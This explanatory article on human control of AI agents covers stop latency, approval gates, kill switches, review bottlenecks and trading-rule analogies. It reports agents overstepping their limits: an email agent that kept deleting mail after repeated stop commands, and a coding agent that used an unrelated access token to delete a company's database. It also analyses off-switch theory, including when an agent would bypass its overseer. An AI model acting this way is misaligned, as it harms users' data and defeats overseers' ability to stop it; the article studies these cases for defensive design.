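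$$\frac{180 + 60 + 30}{30} = 9$$

more payments. At 2,000 euros each, ten wrong payments come to 20,000 euros. The company can shorten the delay in several ways:

| Change | Delay | Further payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 seconds | 9 |
| Stop signal takes 5 seconds | 245 seconds | 8 |
| Manager pauses before deciding | 210 seconds | 7 |
| Software notices within 10 seconds and pauses the agent, with a 5-second signal | 15 seconds | 0 |

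Noticing the fault takes up two-thirds of the delay, so a faster stop button prevents only one more payment. Automatic pausing helps far more, and kill switches in financial trading work on the same principle. But software can react only to faults that someone has specified, such as a payment whose account doesn't match the supplier's. A person watching the agent may notice a fault that nobody thought of, though minutes later.

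Rolling approval also limits the damage. If the manager releases five payments at a time and the first is wrong, at most four more can follow before the agent has to ask again. That happens after two and a half minutes, sooner than the manager would notice the fault by watching. The agent then waits while he looks at the next five, so he has time to find the mistake, though he may release them without finding it.

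### Payments already on their way

When the stop takes effect, the last payment may still be in transit between the harness and the bank. Closing the connection then doesn't cancel the payment and may lose the bank's reply, so the harness should refuse new submissions but keep listening for replies, perhaps for a minute.

Once the bank has sent the money, the company can only ask for it back. But if the bank held all ten wrong payments until 5 p.m., the company could cancel every one and lose nothing, even though the manager took four and a half minutes to react. A cancellation period can therefore be more useful than a faster stop.

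The harness also has to empty its queues when it stops an agent. If the bank's service was briefly down, a payment may be queued for a retry. Unless the harness removes it, that payment will go out after everyone believes the agent has halted.

### An agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked with a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software shortens the agent's context to make room, and her instruction to wait disappeared.

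A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to trash every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

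It's unclear how much email Yue lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's posts describe a deletion under way but give no total.

Yue's approval gate and her stop command were both just text for a language model. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read her messages and carried on, or whether they waited in a queue while it worked. Either way, a stop that the harness handled by itself would have been more reliable. The harness can check before each tool call whether someone has pressed stop, and refuse the call if so. This check works without the model reading a message, and compaction can't remove it. The stop button should also work from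 a phone.

Afterwards, OpenClaw produced an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is also only text in the agent's context, so the next compaction could remove it. In its interim advice of August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to consider this risk in long tasks and to repeat critical instructions where necessary. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC also tells them not to rely on prompts alone.

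### Why an agent might avoid a stop, or allow it

Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction. In theory, an agent could also avoid a stop because it learned that stops reduce its reward, or because it inferred that it can't reach its goal after someone switches it off.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can change what an agent learns to do. It describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose that sorting earns 6 points and fetching earns 10, but it rains half the time and the robot earns nothing when it is switched off. Fetching then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

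Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as someone else temporarily choosing the agent's actions, not as part of the agent's task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as if it expected no further interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or cause them.

Some learning methods come close to this already. A program that learns by *Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

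$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum refers to the best next action, even if a person forces the program to take another one. A related method called *Sarsa* uses the action the program really takes next, so forced actions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. One condition is that interruptions leave the program enough chances to try every action in every state.

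These results are about programs that learn from being interrupted. They don't cover an agent that can foresee a stop it has never experienced, as a planning agent might. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed such a case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. It doesn't know $U$, but the person does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ will allow the action if $U$ is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so the options are worth

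$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U]}_{\text{act}}, \qquad \underbrace{0}_{\text{switch off}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]}_{\text{wait}}.$$

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average, but waiting is worth 7, because the person will stop the action if it is bad. A robot that has the same goals as the person should therefore not disable its off switch.

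This incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is sure, even mistakenly, that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and any disadvantage to delay is a reason to act at once. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the incentive to obey a shutdown command can disappear if programmers incorrectly specify what the robot might value.

The argument also needs a person who decides well. Suppose the person stops a share $r$ of bad actions and wrongly stops a share $f$ of good ones. Waiting is then worth

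$$0.7\,(1-f) \times 10 - 0.3\,(1-r) \times 20.$$

If the person stops only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, and also stops 15% of good ones, waiting for the person's decision is worth about 0.77, compared with 1 for acting without it. A robot using these estimates would have a reason to bypass the person, even though they shared the same goals. It would be applying the rule for approval gates, with nothing subtracted for the review itself.

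Current language-model agents don't choose their actions by calculating expected utility, so the game describes a design that people could aim for but that companies can't buy today. In tests, some models have failed to comply with shutdown.

### What a stop has to reach

A company should therefore be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the agents' connection to the model behind them.

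For the invoice agent, the list is longer:

| What the stop must reach | What may continue otherwise |
|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent chooses and runs more actions |
| Its sub-agents | A second agent goes on changing bank details |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | A delayed payment goes out an hour later |
| Credentials | A program that the agent started can still log in to the bank |
| The network | That program can still send data to other services |
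| The link to the model | Copies of the agent on other machines still get new decisions |

Killing the process is unreliable on its own, because many servers automatically restart a program that dies. Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions but does not stop payments already in a queue.

According to Turner's account, the NCSC advises keeping credentials (keys, access grants and logged-in sessions) valid for as short a time as possible. If a bank login lasts ten minutes and the company fails to withdraw it, a runaway agent can still submit 20 payments. The advice also describes a proxy that adds the credentials to each request, so that the agent never holds them. Closing the proxy stops every request that goes through it.

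The company should first block the agent's route to the bank, while the harness can still receive replies and write the log, and then kill the process. This works only if the agent and the harness are separate programs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends a similar separation, where possible, between the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model.

Someone also has to be available to use the switch. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent, and suggests that organisations initially run experiments during office hours. In Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". The invoice run lasts about 20 minutes, so a manager who has to reach his boss first may find that all 40 payments have already been sent.

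An outsider may notice a problem before the company running the agent does, but can ask for a stop only if they know whom to contact. The NCSC therefore also wants others to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with, for example from its internet address. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it in July. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed assessment from the same month that found 19 cases, in 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations.

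### Stand-down drills

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes that organisations test whether they can stop agents before giving them access to any system. In a *stand-down drill*, they tell an agent to stop, then check that it has lost access to systems and ceased all activity. The article recommends including agents that work as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together.

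For the invoice agent, the company could connect the harness to a test bank and send the stop signal at random moments, including halfway through a submission. It would check whether any request reached the bank afterwards, whether the old login still worked, whether a sub-agent was still running, and whether the log accounted for every payment. It would also measure how long the signal takes, to replace the 30 seconds assumed above.

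Even if an agent stops correctly in 20 drills in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still almost 14%. The company can use software to repeat the drill hundreds of times, but it should also have the people on duty run it, because they account for most of the delay.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Even a stop that works in every drill may come too late. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whom Raj quotes in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an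 unrelated file, and deleted the volume with a single request that required no confirmation.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees on the main points. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make this obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

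Crane wrote that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab explains that they only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

The manager in the invoice example needs 270 seconds to stop an agent, 30 times as long as this deletion took. Closer monitoring wouldn't have helped much, because a single request caused the harm and there was no series of requests to interrupt. Only a control applied before the request took effect could have prevented it, such as confirmation by a person or a token valid only for domains. The control also had to be at Railway or in the token, because a gate on the agent's deletion tool would have missed a request that the agent wrote itself and sent directly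 to Railway.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those made through the older interface. This moves the commit point, so a person who needs 270 seconds, or even a day, can still save the data. A similar delay wouldn't help if an agent published a company's customer records, because other people could copy them within seconds. An action like that needs approval before it runs.

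## How much speed does each arrangement cost?

When an action needs approval before it runs, the agent has to wait, sometimes for far longer than the work itself takes. To compare arrangements, let $A$ be the time the agent needs for its own work. At gate $i$, the request waits for a time $w_i$ before the reviewer opens it, and the review takes $v_i$. If the agent can do useful work for a time $b_i$ meanwhile, the whole run takes

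$$T = A + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; w_i + v_i - b_i).$$

For the invoice run, $A$ is 1,215 seconds. Suppose the manager takes two minutes to open a request and 20 seconds to review one action, and the agent does nothing in the meantime. Each gate then adds 140 seconds. If he approves all 243 actions, the run takes

$$1{,}215 + 243 \times 140 = 35{,}235 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 9.8 hours, compared with 20 minutes unaided.

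The table compares this with other arrangements. Approving a plan involves the same two-minute wait but five minutes of review. The eight risky actions are the three changes to bank details and, in this version of the run, five payments that are much larger than the rest.

| Arrangement | Total time | Manager's reviewing time | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 minutes | None | All 243 actions |
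| Automated gate, 1 second for each of the 83 outside actions | 22 minutes | None | Bad actions the gate misses, and facts it can't look up, such as who owns an account |
| One plan approval | 27 minutes | 5 minutes | Amounts and accounts still unknown, and later changes of plan |
| A person approves the eight risky actions | 39 minutes | Under 3 minutes | 35 payments and 40 emails |
| A person approves every action | 9.8 hours | 81 minutes | Nothing on paper, but he would miss most bad actions if he performed like Anthropic's testers |

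The slowest arrangement is therefore not the safest, although it takes more than 20 times as long as a plan approval.

The automated gate adds little time only if it rarely blocks good actions. Each run has 83 outside actions. At Claude Code's error rates, the gate would wrongly block about one action every three runs if it used both passes, and about seven per run if it used only the first. The checks would take 83 seconds per run, but if the manager had to settle each of those seven blocks, that would add more than 16 minutes.

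### Most of the delay is waiting

Having the manager approve every action adds almost nine and a half hours to the run, but he spends only 81 minutes of that reviewing. For the other eight hours, requests wait for him to open them. Reviewing each action in 10 seconds instead of 20 would only shorten the run to 9.1 hours, while opening each request after one minute instead of two would shorten it to 5.7. Rushing the review therefore saves little time and would probably make him miss more problems.

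He could remove the two-minute wait by watching the screen and answering immediately. The run would then take an hour and 41 minutes, but he couldn't do any other work in that time. A company that wants faster answers has to give up some of that other work.

### Batches and parallel work

Sorting the invoice actions by risk left 44 decisions: 40 payments, three changes of bank details and one release of all the emails. At 20 seconds each, these take the manager 14 minutes and 40 seconds to review, however the harness groups them. The grouping changes only the number of waits:

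| How the requests reach the manager | Waits | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44 | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Bank changes together, payments in groups of five, emails together | 10 | 55 minutes |
| Bank changes together, all payments together, emails together | 3 | 41 minutes |

With three waits, the manager reviews all 43 actions that are hard to undo, and the run takes only two minutes longer than when he gets eight separate requests. But the 20 seconds are too short for a bank change if he phones the supplier. Three five-minute calls would add about 14 minutes.

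In a large batch, some approvals are old by the time the agent uses them. The manager needs more than 13 minutes to review 40 payments, and the agent can't submit any until he releases the list. If each approval lasted five minutes from his decision, most would expire before he released the list. A group of five takes under two minutes to review and 25 seconds to submit, so all five approvals would still be valid.

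Batches also reduce the risk of a very long wait. Suppose each request has an independent 1-in-50 chance of arriving just as the manager goes into an hour-long meeting. The chance that at least one gets stuck is about 59% with 44 separate requests and about 6% with three batches.

Parallel work can remove some of the remaining delay. While the manager decides on one group of five payments, the agent can read, match, compare and draft the next five, which takes 100 seconds. It can do this seven times in the run, which saves almost 12 minutes and cuts the total from 55 minutes to 43. The agent needs to know which steps don't depend on the pending decision, for example from a plan that records which outputs each step needs. A ReAct agent that chooses every step from the last result may have nothing to do until the manager replies.

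Running more agents in parallel also makes use of waiting time, until the reviewer runs out of time. If each invoice run takes a manager almost 15 minutes to review, he can handle at most four runs an hour, even if he does nothing else. At five runs an hour, requests arrive faster than he can answer them, and the wait keeps growing.

### Approvals that can wait for days

Some approvals can wait for days without keeping the agent running. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes a gate that stores a task's state and can hold it for months. In one example, the software validates an expense claim, pauses until a person decides, and then processes the claim. If nobody decides within seven days, the software raises an error and ends the task. In a second example, the software sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

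If the invoice agent asks about a payment at 4:50 p.m. on Friday and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the request waits for more than 64 hours. The company loses little if the invoice isn't due for another month, but it could miss an early-payment discount, or could anger a supplier if the invoice is already late. In the rule for gates, the cost of delay means this loss, not the number of hours. The company should store each invoice as a separate task so that one unanswered question doesn't hold up the other 39 payments.

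Cloudflare's example validates the expense only before the pause. A payment held over a weekend would still need the usual check at submission.

### What happens when companies remove approval requests

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, found approval requests so slow that they automated them before Claude Code offered an automated gate. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that one engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small language model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person over Slack. At that rate, the invoice manager would get about 24 requests, and the run would take roughly an hour and a quarter, not counting the time for the model's checks.

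Zhou now runs three or four sessions in parallel with auto mode, Claude Code's automated gate. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before they take effect). If the agent had needed an approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have waited all night.

The users in Vorwerck's article still make some decisions themselves. Zhou checks comments on colleagues' code before the agent posts them. An engineer at Gusto verifies every action by hand when the agent works on production systems. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set the gate not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they illustrate how the gate can help but not how often it does.

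Anthropic also claims that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether this compares them with other users or with their own earlier work. If it compares them with other users, much of the difference could have existed before anyone turned on auto mode, because people who already produce a lot of code have more reason to want fewer interruptions.

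*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Before the early adopters started using AI coding tools, they were already opening more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. The study therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output.

According to another Anthropic figure, reported by Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If approval requests had been the main limit on developers' output, removing so many of them should have raised it by more than 25%. Developers probably did other work while the agent waited, and someone still has to review the finished code.

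### When output outgrows review

The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this second limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company met its goal.

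Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

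At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. For those with a written human comment, that threshold reached 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Overall times recovered mainly because more pull requests skipped review with written human comments. The study doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading, but reading can account for little of a delay lasting several days.

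Merge rates stayed about the same, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss many defects and security problems.

The size of the productivity gain is uncertain too. Developers chose when to start using AI, and different methods put the average gain from adoption between about 14% and 42%, with the lowest estimates not significant at the 5% level. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case. They also studied reviews of finished code, where people wait hours or days, rather than requests to run a single action.

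The pattern in open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. Weighting by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific users account for much of it. Among highly automated contributors, which the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI agent closed without any explicit review.

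These figures suggest that a company can't keep assuming the timing model's two-minute wait when it adds agents. As requests increase, people take longer to answer them or review them less closely.

### Trading, where nobody can approve each order

In stock trading, software sends orders much faster than any person can approve them, so regulators require automatic limits. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

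According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), having a person do the checks may be enough if a broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. Once any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks before the trade must be automatic.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in 2012, when this rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, which still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated that program. In 2005, Knight had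 moved the counter that the program used to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the program.

On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old program, which kept sending smaller orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Reviewing each trade for 20 seconds would have taken one person about two and a half years without a break.

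Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

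The engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Even if someone had stopped the router within the invoice manager's four and a half minutes, about 400,000 trades would have gone through at the average rate.

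Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first charges under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). A limit that blocked orders automatically would have contained the loss before anyone found the cause. But firms don't always apply the rule well. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that left certain types of order out of their checks or set unreasonable limits.

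### Human decisions under the EU's trading rules

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm uses it or changes it substantially, but does not require a person to approve each trade. The firm must first set limits on the number of different securities the algorithm trades; the price, value and number of its orders; the positions it can build up; and the number of markets it uses.

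During trading, software blocks orders outside the limits. It also counts how often a strategy has run and, after a preset number of runs, disables the trading system until a designated person turns it back on. This resembles rolling approval, except that a count triggers the decision and the algorithm doesn't have to wait before then. A firm can submit a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk managers check it and a designated person authorises it.

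The regulation also requires a *kill function*, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says a single decision should be enough to withdraw them all. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so at Knight it would have helped only with orders still waiting in the market. The regulation also requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of the event that causes them.

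RTS 6 requires high-frequency trading firms to record every order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. It also requires firms to compare their logs with those of markets and brokers, in real time if that information is supplied in real time. For the invoice agent, the harness could compare each payment with the bank's record before submitting the next.

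### Limits for actions without a price

Payments fit this approach well because each one has an amount and a recipient. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that had entered it. The invoice harness can easily make a similar comparison. If 40 invoices come in, no more than 40 payments should go out, and no invoice should lead to two. These checks don't need a person, so the run still takes about 20 minutes.

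Other actions are harder to limit with a number. The harness can count an email's recipients, but the count doesn't show whether the text contains another supplier's bank details. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the main database with one request, so a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed it. Trading limits can use an order's value as a rough measure of possible harm. A firm can also usually sell shares it bought by mistake, even if at a loss, but it can't make a published customer list private again.

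For such actions, a company can limit what the agent can reach instead of how much it does. It can allow emails only to addresses in the supplier register, or give the agent a login that can't delete anything. These rules are as fast as a numerical limit, but they block some useful work, such as writing to a new supplier.

The EU's authorisation requirement is also harder to apply to language-model agents. A trading firm can test an algorithm and run that same version until the next authorised change. A language-model agent writes a new plan for each day's invoices, so approving the agent as a whole guarantees less about what it will do next. Companies should at least treat a new model as a substantial update and test the agent again before it handles real payments.

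If the remaining actions can't be limited in these ways and are too risky for a classifier alone, they have to wait for a person. The delay may be small if these actions are rare and the agent has other work. If the invoice agent tries to email someone outside the register and the manager takes two hours to answer, only that email is late, provided nothing else in the run depends on it.
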